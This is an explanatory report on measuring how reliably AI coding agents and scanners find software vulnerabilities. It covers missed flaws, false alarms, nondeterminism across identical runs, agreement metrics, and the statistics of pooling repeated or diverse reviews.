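When the agents missed a flaw, it was usually because they never looked at the right code. In C and C++, 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45 came from not recognising the functions involved or not examining the places that call them. In one case, a function in the Linux kernel allocates memory for a message by calling `nlmsg_new` and then returns early without releasing it. Both agents searched the file for functions that allocate memory, but the file has more than 17,000 lines and neither identified this function. Missed flaws tended to be in longer files.

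Li and colleagues then gave the agents a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory, and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks. With the list, Codex found 45 leaks instead of 34, Claude Code found 48 instead of 40, and CodeQL found 28 instead of 3. The agents had therefore missed many of the leaks because they had not collected this information about the project, rather than because their reasoning was too weak.

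Other misses were reasoning errors. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, Claude Code identified a function that allocates a buffer and releases it near the end. It classified the code as safe, but the function can return 46 lines earlier without releasing the buffer.

The researchers also ran the tools on 24 current projects and parts of projects, where nobody knew what flaws existed. Codex reported 44 warnings, of which 35 were real flaws, and Claude Code reported 131, of which 28 were real. Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code made 21, which the researchers think helps explain the difference. The specialised and conventional tools did much worse. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings of one type for a single multimedia project, and about three-quarters of those sampled were false.

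Across all the tools, 63% of the false alarms came from treating a harmless operation as a dangerous one, and 15% from not following the code across functions or files. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because one function returns without releasing the memory it allocated, but the function that calls it releases that memory.

The researchers had Codex decide which warnings were real, including its own, which could have favoured it. They checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with about 94%.

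Two agents reported 44 and 131 warnings across tens of millions of lines of code, so they probably missed some vulnerabilities. In the text editor Vim, for instance, Codex reported no uses of freed memory, and Claude Code reported six, all false positives. Nobody knows how many such bugs Vim contains, so these results can't be used to calculate recall.

### What the answer key leaves out

Defenders of AI reviewers object that scoring them against a list of known flaws is unfair, because a finding that isn't on the list may still be real. IBM's researchers make this point about their own comparison, and call the disclosed CVEs a lower bound on the true positives.

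The objection is sound in principle for precision, but it matters more for some reviewers than others. On the 265 known flaws, Li and colleagues counted a warning as false if it concerned a file with a known flaw but did not match that flaw. By this measure, 46% of Codex's warnings and 31% of Claude Code's were correct. On the current projects, where they had each warning judged separately, the figures were 80% and 21%. The projects differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that matching warnings against the list counted many of Codex's real findings as false, but few of Claude Code's.

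Unmatched findings aren't necessarily real either. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looks at reports from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. The developers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and is critical of Anthropic's programme, but curl's developers decided which reports to reject.

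Recall measured against an incomplete list of flaws can be too low or too high. In the wolfSSL test, the Codex harness reported 52 findings and matched 22 of the 64 known flaws. If the other 30 findings were all distinct real bugs, the harness would have found 52 of 94 known flaws, and its recall would rise from 34% to 55%. Any flaws still undiscovered would lower that figure, and 57 of them would bring it back to 34%.

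The wolfSSL test suggests that flaws that every reviewer misses are common. Its five configurations together found 43 of the 64 known flaws and missed the other 21. BUGSTONE-E2E's pooled recall was 55% (35 of 64). If there had been no release notes and the researchers had used the five configurations' combined findings as their answer key, the 21 missed flaws would have been left out, and that recall would have been 81% (35 of 43).

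Release notes have the same weakness to a lesser degree. They list only the flaws that somebody found, and flaws that are easy for people and AI models to find are more likely to be listed. Recall measured against such a list therefore tends to overstate recall against all the flaws present. The nine flaws from Anthropic's programme are a clear example, because an AI reviewer found them.

### Do the newest models change this?

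The models in these tests are no longer the strongest. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic was offering vetted security teams Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Given the jump between Firefox 148 and Firefox 150, a newer model in a good harness would probably beat 52% on wolfSSL. Discovery counts, however large, are weak evidence of how much closer to 100% it would come. The article also reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, so even the number found is uncertain.

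In November 2026, Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it would publish serious vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them, down from 90. One reason, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), is that the company increasingly sees different searches find the same flaws. This could mean that few undiscovered flaws remain. It could also mean that more people are running similar models on the same popular projects and finding the same easy bugs, while the hard ones stay hidden. Anthropic gave no rediscovery rate that could distinguish these explanations.

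Most flaws that AI reviewers find are not yet public. On Anthropic's dashboard, 5,087 findings had gone to maintainers by November, but only 230 CVE records had been issued. Two companies could therefore have found many of the same bugs without either one knowing, even though only 85 of NOVA's 14,090 findings matched anything in the public record.

Repeating the wolfSSL procedure would give a more direct answer. It would need a new snapshot, the current models, several programs in different languages, and flaws disclosed after the models' training data ends.

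## Do identical reviews report the same vulnerabilities?

A recall score describes what a review found in one run. When the same review runs again, the findings change, and the score may change too.

An early demonstration was Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, had Anthropic's Claude Code review three open-source web applications three times each with the same prompt. It used Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. The prompt asked for one type of flaw, a missing check on whether a user may access a particular item, which could let one user download another's report. In one application, the three runs reported 3, 6 and 11 flaws, and the lists only partly overlapped. In Semgrep's main experiment, all ten flaws of this type that Claude Code reported in that application were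 real, so the run with three findings had probably missed several.

Newer models still find different vulnerabilities when they review the same code twice. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, published in October 2026, two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of a production program found 101 and 89 confirmed security flaws. Both runs found 70 of the 120 distinct flaws, a Jaccard index of 0.58. The researchers merged reports with the same root cause and counted only findings that passed independent review, so false alarms and differences in wording explain little of the variation.

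Inconsistent results cause trouble for the people who fix the flaws. Semgrep points out that tracking systems often assume someone has fixed a flaw once it disappears from the scan results. With an AI reviewer, the flaw may still be there, and the next run may report it again as new.

### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a chat, a different draw may change only the wording, but an agent's output also contains its next action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that one different token can therefore change which file the agent inspects or whether it stops.

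A long review contains many such draws. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an AI security-testing tool whose customers noticed the effect. Two of them had rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. The paper gives an upper limit on how often two runs can match exactly. If a run makes L sampled decisions, and no decision has more than a probability κ of going the same way twice, then

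P(two runs make all the same decisions) ≤ κ^L

With 500 decisions and κ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.7%. This limit applies to the route a run takes, but two runs can reach the same findings by different routes, for instance by reading the same files in a different order. The paper recommends taking some decisions away from the model. Ordinary code can remove duplicate findings, sort the rest and look up each one's severity in a fixed table, so that small differences between runs don't reach the report.

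Identical requests can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds the 0.1 away, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities when the service is busy, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

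*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. When the researchers changed the calculation so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 outputs were the same. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors also changed the answers, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

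Customers can seldom control any of this. Fully repeatable serving is slower, which may be why operators use it mostly for debugging and verification, according to *LLM-42* (2026). Some models, such as GPT-5, don't let customers set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

Small differences grow because an agent's early choices determine what it reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 60,000 attempts by coding agents at 500 programming tasks. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, then went on to different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to make output more predictable, didn't make success rates any steadier from run to run, and it lowered one model's success rate from 31% to 20%.

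The same thing could happen in a review of the company website. One run might start by searching for file operations and reach the download endpoint within minutes. Another might start with the login code, follow it from module to module until the context window fills up, and finish without opening the download code. Semgrep attributes its differing results to this kind of overload and to the details that agents lose when they compress their notes, but it did not test this explanation.

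Checking the findings adds more variation. In the October study, each model reviewed its own findings in a separate session and dropped those it judged to be wrong. Across 24 runs by twelve models, this step kept 3,979 real defects and discarded 455, including both ordinary bugs and security flaws. The check relies on the same kind of sampling as the original review, so a flaw that one run discards may survive in the next.

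Models also sometimes report one example of a repeated flaw and then stop. Suppose five endpoints on the website all have the path traversal flaw. One run reports the first endpoint, and another reports the fourth. Both runs found the same kind of mistake, but their lists don't overlap, and each misses four vulnerable endpoints. Snyk's researchers give stopping early as a reason why models miss repeated flaws. This explanation fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that models missed most of the flaws in files containing nine.

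### Three measures of agreement

Researchers measure stability in several ways, and the same runs can look stable by one measure and unstable by another. In the imaginary program with ten flaws, Monday's run reported flaws 1 to 6 and Tuesday's reported 4 to 8. Suppose a third identical run on Wednesday reports flaws 1, 4, 5 and 8. Leaving aside false alarms, the ten flaws divide as follows.

| Flaws | Runs that reported them | Most common outcome | Share of runs with that outcome |
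|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 3 of 3 | reported | 100% |
| 1, 6, 8 | 2 of 3 | reported | 67% |
| 2, 3, 7 | 1 of 3 | missed | 67% |
| 9, 10 | 0 of 3 | missed | 100% |

The Jaccard index compares two runs at a time. It is 3/8 for Monday and Tuesday, 3/7 for Monday and Wednesday, and 3/6 for Tuesday and Wednesday, for an average of 0.43. The three runs found eight different flaws, and only flaws 4 and 5 appeared in every run, so the share of findings seen in every run is 2/8, or 25%.

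Modal agreement is the share of runs that had the most common outcome for an item, averaged over all items. Here it is (4 × 100% + 6 × 67%) / 10, or 80%.

The three runs therefore score 25%, 43% or 80%, depending on the measure. Modal agreement is the highest partly because it counts missing flaws 9 and 10 in every run as agreement. It also can't fall below 67% with three runs and two possible outcomes. The share of findings seen in every run, by contrast, falls as researchers add runs. If a reviewer reports a flaw 90% of the time, it has an 81% chance of reporting it in both of two runs but only a 35% chance of reporting it in all of ten, so scores from two runs and ten runs can't be compared directly.

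### Five runs on ten small projects

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, from June 2026, was designed to measure how consistent repeated reviews are. Snyk's researchers had five configurations of Claude review each of ten small JavaScript web applications five times, for a total of 250 runs. The configurations combined Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with different effort settings, and all used the same prompt and the Claude Code harness.

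All 44 reference findings come from Snyk's own commercial scanner, Snyk Code. The scanner also ran five times and scored 100%, which only means it reproduced its own output. The researchers acknowledge this and present the benchmark as a test of agreement and repeatability.

| Configuration | Reference findings matched at least once | Matched in all five runs | Unmatched findings | Unmatched, in all five runs | Unmatched, in only one run |
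|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium effort | 25 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 26 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 35 | 26 | 36 | 6 | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 36 | 29 | 60 | 5 | 37 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 36 | 29 | 54 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 158 | 134 | 161 | 22 | 80 |

Of the 158 findings that matched a known flaw, 134 (85%) recurred in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't, only 22 (14%) recurred in all five, and 80 appeared just once. These totals combine all configurations, so a flaw counts once for each configuration that found it. Snyk's researchers conclude that models report the known flaws consistently and that most of the variation between runs is in their other findings.

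Part of this contrast may come from the scoring. A finding matches a reference finding if it names the same type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file. An unmatched finding counts as a repeat only if it has the same type, file and line. If a model reports the same flaw two lines further down in its second run, a matched finding still counts as stable, but an unmatched one counts as two separate findings.

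The October study also suggests that repeated reviews report known flaws less consistently in larger programs. Although it compared only confirmed flaws, most models' two runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 to 0.6. The program's size is a likely reason. An agent can read a whole Snyk project in one session, so it rarely has to choose which files to open, but the production program in the October study had about 150 files to examine.

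The configurations that varied least between runs also found the fewest vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 reference findings in every run but never matched the other 19. The two Sonnet configurations were less consistent but matched 36 each. The October study shows the same pattern among newer models. Its most stable model, Google's small open model Gemma-4-31B, had a Jaccard index of 0.83, but its two runs together found just 23 of the 265 security flaws the models found collectively. GLM-5.3, a much stronger open model, had an index of 0.51 but found 160.

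### Perfect agreement on an incomplete or wrong list

One of Snyk's projects is a to-do list application with about 380 lines of JavaScript, in which users can upload and delete attachments. The best configuration on this project, Opus 4.6 at high effort, had the same F1 score of 40% against Snyk's reference in all five runs. In every run, it missed all the path traversal flaws in the reference and two of the three findings about missing limits on resource use. A team that judged the review by its repeatability would have had no reason to suspect these omissions.

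Snyk Code missed a flaw in the same application. The function that deletes a to-do item inserts an identifier directly into the text of a database command, so an attacker who controls the identifier can change the command. This is known as SQL injection. All 25 model runs reported the flaw. Snyk's scoring counted it as unmatched, but the researchers think it is probably real and that their scanner should have found it.

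In the second project, all 25 runs again reported SQL injection, but this time the code under review was not vulnerable to it. The code builds a database command from user input in the same careless way, then passes it to a mock function that prints the command and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. One could still defend the report as a warning, since the flaw would become real if a developer replaced the mock with a working database.

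Both findings have the same type and perfect agreement between runs, so a reader can tell them apart only by reading the helper function. Agreement can show that a model reaches a conclusion consistently, but the model may be repeating a mistake, particularly when the code looks like a familiar vulnerability.

### Web plugins and a flaw that nobody found

A vulnerability that every review misses is harder to notice than a false alarm that every review repeats, because the reports give no one a reason to check for it. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four plugins for WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. Each plugin contained one recently disclosed vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The researchers wrote five prompts, from a bare "Find vuln."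 to a detailed procedure, and ran every combination of model, plugin and prompt three times, producing 360 reports.

A vulnerability counted as found only if the report named the right type, endpoint and parameter. Each model had 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. A combination counted as consistent if all three runs found the flaw or all three missed it.

No model found the flaw in one of the plugins, Responsive Lightbox, in any of 90 attempts. These failures make every model look more consistent, because identical reviews always gave the same result in five of each model's 20 combinations, so the last column of the table leaves that plugin out.

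| Model | Flaws found, all runs | Consistent combinations, of 20 | Consistent without Responsive Lightbox, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 48% | 19 (95%) | 14 (93%) |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 47% | 17 (85%) | 12 (80%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 15 (75%) | 10 (67%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 15 (75%) | 10 (67%) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 10 (50%) | 5 (33%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 10 (50%) | 5 (33%) |

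Gemini was the most consistent, but it found fewer flaws than Claude. Half of Qwen 3.5's combinations gave mixed results across the three rounds, so it was finding different flaws each time, even though it found exactly 35% of the flaws in every round.

The missed flaw is cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run their own code in another visitor's browser. The plugin first neutralises the dangerous characters in a visitor's comment, but a later step rewrites the result and makes the attack possible again. Neef and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models that reached this code judged it safe because of the first step. The flaw also requires a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code. The researchers confirmed that the published attack still worked on the version they tested.

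The study covers only four plugins, and nobody checked most of the more than 1,600 findings in the reports. Three rounds are also too few to rank the models with confidence. MiniMax found 50%, 35% and 60% of the flaws in successive rounds, while Gemini found 50%, 50% and 45%, so Gemini led by 15 percentage points in the second round and trailed by 15 in the third.

In a much larger experiment outside security, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026, *Identical Runs, Different Results*) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Scores varied more between identical runs than average scores did between pairings. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

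### Ten runs and 81% agreement

The only study here with a modal agreement score, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), is about writing and repairing code, so it is weaker evidence about AI review than its headline figure suggests. A model writes a short Python program from one of 26 prompts, a second model instance reviews it, and the first model uses the review to repair it. Two rule-based scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, then count the remaining flaws. The verdict is "pass" if they find none, "partial" if they find fewer than the model's usual number before repair, and "fail" otherwise. Surikov ran four Claude models in two versions of this process, ten times each.

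On average, a prompt got its most common verdict in about 81% of its ten runs, a measure called modal agreement. Only about 8 of the 26 prompts, on average, got the same verdict all ten times. Fair coin flips would average about 62% modal agreement over ten runs.

The choice of measure affects which version of the process looks steadier. With Claude Opus 4.8, modal agreement was nearly the same whether the repairing model saw only the AI review (83.1%) or also saw the scanners' first results (82.7%). But the number of prompts with the same verdict in all ten runs rose from 7 to 11 when the model also saw the scanner results.

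Each run starts by writing new code, so the 81% reflects variation in writing, reviewing and repairing, but none from the rule-based scanners. Surikov's design can't separate the reviewer's share, so ten reviews of one unchanged program might agree more or less often than this.

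## Can repeated and pooled reviews close the gap?

When two runs of the same review miss different flaws, the obvious remedy is to run it several times and keep everything that any run reports. Suppose a review has probability p of finding a particular vulnerability in one run, and the runs are independent. The probability that k runs all miss it is then

(1 − p)^k

If a review finds the path traversal in the download endpoint half the time, the chance that four runs all miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Even if a single run finds a flaw only 20% of the time, the chance that 21 runs all miss it is less than 1%.

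The formula holds for one vulnerability whose p is known. It overestimates how many flaws repeated runs will find if a reviewer's average recall is used as the p of every flaw. For example, if a program has ten flaws, each with p = 0.5, four runs find 9.4 of them on average. If instead five flaws are easy, with p = 0.9, and five are hard, with p = 0.1, the average recall is still 50%, but four runs find only 6.7 flaws on average and ten runs find 8.3, because the extra runs mostly find the easy flaws again.

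Measured results show the same shortfall. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used 2,457 bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws, that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed in the 18 months after a snapshot. One run of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of them on average, and five runs together found 26.7%. If each bug had the same 15.9% chance of being found in every run, five runs would have found 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58%.

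### Runs that tend to miss the same flaws

A better model treats each vulnerability as a coin and each review run as a toss, where heads means the run finds the vulnerability. The coins are fair on average, but some favour heads and others tails. If a coin drawn at random lands tails three times, a fourth tails is more likely than not, because the coin probably favours tails.

The beta-binomial distribution describes this situation with two numbers, the average chance p and a concentration κ, which measures how alike the coins are. When κ is very large, every coin's chance is close to p and the simple formula holds. When κ is small, many coins land the same way on nearly every flip. Statisticians call the extra spread in the counts overdispersion.

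*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper, estimated κ at about 6.8 for AI reviewers. It comes from AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection. AISLE's researchers chose 50 CVEs because models found them inconsistently, then ran 50 models ten times on each, for a total of 25,000 trials.

Some statisticians define the concentration differently, so the meaning of κ matters. In *HoF-Bench*, a later AISLE study, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) set the beta distribution's two parameters to κp and κ(1 − p). They also write that a smaller κ means that runs agree less than independent coin tosses would. Under their formula, a smaller κ means that runs agree more. Their statement also conflicts with their finding that repeated runs are more correlated than independent ones.

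If κ has the same definition in both papers, then p = 0.5 and κ = 6.8 make both parameters 3.4. The probability that k runs all miss the flaw is a product of k factors:

(3.4/6.8) × (4.4/7.8) × (5.4/8.8) × …

| Runs, all of which missed the flaw | Probability if runs are independent | Probability with κ = 6.8 | Chance that the next run finds it, with κ = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 44% |
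| 4 | 6% | 11% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 13% |

After ten runs, the flaw is about 19 times as likely to be still undetected as the simple formula predicts, even though the correlation between any two runs is only 1/(κ + 1), or 0.13. This is because a flaw that ten runs have missed is probably one of the hard ones, so the eleventh run has a 20% chance of finding it instead of 50% (last column).

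Even these figures are probably optimistic for ordinary code, which also contains flaws that nearly every run finds and flaws that almost no run finds. The pattern also occurs outside security. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found overdispersion on competition mathematics and on a benchmark of agents using software tools. Standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty of the scores there, although they ranked the agents in almost the same order.

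Repeated runs can't find a flaw with p = 0. A flaw has p = 0 when the harness never shows the model the relevant code, or when the model makes the same mistake every time it reads that code. An owner can't tell from the results alone whether a missed flaw has p = 0 or is just very hard to find. Six models missed the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin in all 90 attempts, but a flaw with a 1% chance of being found per attempt would also be missed in all 90 about 40% of the time.

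### Ten runs on Pillow

IBM's ten runs on Pillow show how quickly repeated reviews lose their value. The researchers gave gpt-5-mini the same 8,115 places to judge each time, so the differences came only from the model's verdicts. An average run found 134 of the 243 distinct findings, or 55%. If every finding had a 55% chance of appearing in each run, fewer than one would appear in all ten runs, and about one would appear in only one run. *The History Is the Detector* reports that 56 findings appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one, so many findings had a chance far above or below 55%.

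The model gave 93% of the places the same verdict every time. The 509 places where it switched between "bug" and "false alarm" were in only 153 of the 1,345 batches that the harness sent it. One agent judges a whole batch, and places in the same batch tended to switch together, so one bad judgment could remove several findings from a run.

Each run cost about $161, which makes it possible to price the extra findings.

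| Runs pooled | Distinct findings, on average | New findings per added run | Cost per new finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 134 | $1.20 |
| 2 | 166 | 32 | $5 |
| 3 | 184 | 18 | $9 |
| 5 | 208 | 12 | $13 |
| 10 | 243 | 7 | $23 |

Each of the last two rows is an average over the runs added since the row above it. The prices cover only the model's judgments, and IBM's researchers did not test whether the findings in these runs were real.

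Pooling also made the results somewhat more stable. Two single runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.62. If two teams had each pooled five of the ten runs, their lists would have had an average index of about 0.71. From the table, each team would have about 208 of the 243 total findings, and the two lists would share about 174. The two pooled reviews would therefore take ten runs in total, and their lists would still differ on more than a quarter of the combined findings.

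### Estimating what every run missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they set traps for several nights and want to know how many species they never caught. The Chao2 method estimates this from how many species they caught on exactly one night and how many on exactly two. If they caught many species on only one night and few on two, there are probably many more to find.

Suppose there are m runs. Write Q₁ for the number of flaws found in exactly one run, Q₂ for those found in exactly two, and Q₀ for those found in none. Flaws differ in their chance p, and the expected counts are sums over all flaws:

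Q₀ = Σ (1 − p)^m

Q₁ = m Σ p(1 − p)^(m−1)

Q₂ = ½ m(m − 1) Σ p²(1 − p)^(m−2)

Each term in the sum for Q₁ is the square root of the product of the matching terms in the other two sums. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a minimum for the number of flaws that nobody has seen:

Q₀ ≥ ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

In the imaginary program from earlier, the runs on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday found eight flaws. Three of them appeared in one run and three in two, so the estimate is (2/3) × 9/6 = 1 unseen flaw. That makes an estimated total of nine, but the program has ten.

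For Pillow, Q₁ is 55 and IBM's estimated total is 302. The researchers don't give Q₂, but the total implies that it is about 23:

243 + 0.9 × 55²/(2 × 23) ≈ 302

By this estimate, ten runs found about 80% of everything that repeated runs of this scanner would eventually report. The figure of 302 is a minimum and counts reported places, including false alarms. There may be no finite total to estimate, because the findings in Paina and colleagues' own repeated runs fitted a model with a stable core of common findings and an infinite pool of rare ones.

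Flaws with p = 0 cause a more serious error. Each adds one to Q₀ but nothing to Q₁ or Q₂, so it has no effect on the estimate. The Repeater, the imaginary reviewer that finds the same five of ten flaws every time, has no findings that appear only once, so Chao2 would estimate that it has missed nothing.

The 21 Pillow vulnerabilities disclosed later show how large this error can be. The model never received the code containing 16 of them. A typical run reported one of the other five, and the ten runs together reported four. Repetition therefore raised recall from 5% to 19%, and more runs couldn't have raised it above 24% (5 of 21). Finding four of the five, or 80%, is in line with the Chao2 estimate, but an owner who read that estimate as the share of all vulnerabilities found would have been badly misled.

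The ceiling is this rigid because IBM's parser lists the same places each time. An agent that chooses which files to open may choose differently in the next run, so repetition could help it more. IBM's researchers also ran OpenAI's Codex security harness ten times on the same version of Pillow, and its findings recurred much less often than their own scanner's. They caution that the two tools report findings at different stages, so the comparison doesn't show which found more vulnerabilities. Cloudflare reports that a single run of its first reviewing tool, a set of instructions for an agent, found about half the bugs that several runs found, and mostly the simpler ones.

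### Another run or another model

A different model may find a flaw that the first one nearly always misses. Suppose model A finds flaw 1 with probability 0.9 and flaw 2 with probability 0.1, while model B has these probabilities reversed. Two runs of A find 1.18 distinct flaws on average, while one run of each model finds 1.82.

*Silent Failures* reports the most striking result for mixing models. The target was to find at least 45 of the 50 CVEs with at least 80% probability. The best model in a single run, which found 26.7 CVEs on average, needed $41 of repeated scans to reach the target, while a mixture of cheap models reached it for under $1. But the researchers selected CVEs that models sometimes find, so the test leaves out the flaws that models never find, which limit pooling in practice. The cost ratio may be very different on an unfiltered codebase.

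HoF-Bench didn't select flaws for being detected inconsistently, but AISLE's own system discovered all 95 of its CVEs. Simecek and colleagues gave ten small models the vulnerable version of each program and named the files to examine, between one and seven per CVE. Each model reviewed every CVE four times. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then judged whether each report described the CVE's flaw, without knowing which model had written the report.

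| Reviews pooled | CVEs found, of 95 |
|---|---|
| Four passes of GPT-5.6 Luna, the best single model | 65 |
| One pass from each of four models (expected) | 68 |
| Twelve passes split across three cheap models | 70 |
| Four passes from each of the ten models, with generated context | 84 |
| The same forty passes, plus forty without generated context | 85 |

The gain from 65 to 68 CVEs is too small to show that diversity beats repetition. The 95% interval for the best model runs from about 56 to 73, and the researchers chose the four models after seeing their results. The price difference is more persuasive, since the twelve cheap passes cost $66 and the four passes of GPT-5.6 Luna cost $128.

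The generated context in the table is a briefing that a model writes before the review, covering the program's purpose, where outside input enters and which parts trust each other. Across all ten models, successful pairings of model and CVE rose from 493 to 514 out of 950 with the briefing, but the uncertainty interval for this gain includes zero. The drop in CVEs that every model missed, from 16 to 11, is a clearer benefit, although the reviews also produced more findings.

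Nine of the 11 missed CVEs are in C programs, including subtle flaws in how curl checks certificates. AISLE's own system had found all 11, so AI review can find them, but none of these ten models did in this harness within four passes each.

Varying the instructions can add more to pooled results than adding other models. *PBT-Bench* (2026) tested agents on property-based testing, in which a tester states a general rule and a tool generates inputs that might break it. A bug counted as reliably found if at least two of three runs found it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to use this method, reliably found 317 of 365 bugs. Pooling those results with the same model's results under ordinary instructions added 30 bugs, and then including all the other models and modes added 16 more. Some of the other models could also have found many of the 30, so the 16 understates what they contribute on their own.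 These were not security reviews, but a team that can use only one model could try pooling its results under different instructions.

Different models also tend to miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared its findings with those of other models. The other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had reported, but only 5% of those that none had. If the models' results had been related only through the type of bug, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. A second model therefore adds much less than an independent reviewer would.

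In the Pillow test, repeated runs of a small model found almost everything that stronger models found. IBM's researchers ran six other models once each on the same 8,115 places. Together, the ten gpt-5-mini runs contained 97% to 99% of the findings of each stronger model they compared, missing at most four from any of them. One GPT-5.5 run cost about $900, as much as five or six gpt-5-mini runs. Repeating the small model works here because the harness had already chosen the places and turned each into a narrow question. If choosing where to look is the difficult part, a stronger model may be worth more.

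Large pools of reviews still miss flaws even without such a fixed list. In the October study *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, 38 of the 265 confirmed security flaws were each found by only one model, although the researchers ran 24 configurations of model and harness twice each. Those 48 runs also missed 65 of the 841 confirmed defects in the study's full record, which includes ordinary bugs. On wolfSSL, five pooled configurations missed 21 of 64 known flaws.

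Agents can also share what they learn. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, summarises an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects and communicated through a shared forum. The group kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, and its findings overlapped surprisingly little with those of agents that had worked separately on assigned code. The agents also agreed with one another too easily, and many of them could repeat the same mistake. Sharing notes helps agents avoid repeating work, but it makes their reviews less independent and so less useful as checks on one another.

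### More findings to check

Pooling adds false alarms as well as real flaws, as it did with the Monday and Tuesday runs on the imaginary program. Keeping only findings that both runs reported removes all three false alarms but leaves three of the eight real flaws.

Paina and colleagues measured the same trade-off on their 20 projects. They defined precision as the share of findings that match a bug the maintainers later fixed. It is low even for good reviewers because most of the other findings were real bugs that nobody had fixed. A single GPT-5.6 Luna run had a precision of 7.0%. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten runs raised it to 10.5%, while pooling the findings from every run raised recall and lowered precision.

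A team with little time might therefore ignore findings that appear in only one run. This would save a lot of work, since half of the findings outside the reference list in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* appeared in just one of five runs, but it would also lose vulnerabilities. If each Pillow run found exactly one of the known vulnerabilities, as a typical run did, the ten runs made ten correct reports spread over four vulnerabilities. No more than one of the four could then have appeared in six or more runs, so a majority vote would have discarded at least three, making the list more stable but less complete. It is sensible to check recurring findings first, but not to discard the rest because they recur less often.

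When several AI judges check the same finding, they also often make the same mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated judgments by language models in 42 settings. A statistical model that ignored these shared mistakes and treated the judgments as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42. Ten matching verdicts on a finding are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

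The amount of extra work varies widely. Without a briefing, the ten models in HoF-Bench reported 3.4 distinct findings for every CVE they found, compared with 4.1 when they had one. The briefings led to 424 more findings and 21 more successful matches, or about 20 extra findings per extra match. Simecek and colleagues did not check the unmatched findings, some of which may be real. In the October study, the share of security reports that reviewers could not confirm ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%, depending on the model, so if a noisy model is added to the pool, the time people spend reviewing its reports can cost more than the computing.

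### Attackers and defenders

Attackers can use pooled reviews too, and they need only one flaw they can exploit. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, which promotes a security model the company sells, describes attackers searching code for "just a single weakness". Defenders have to find and fix every flaw, but they can start looking before attackers do.

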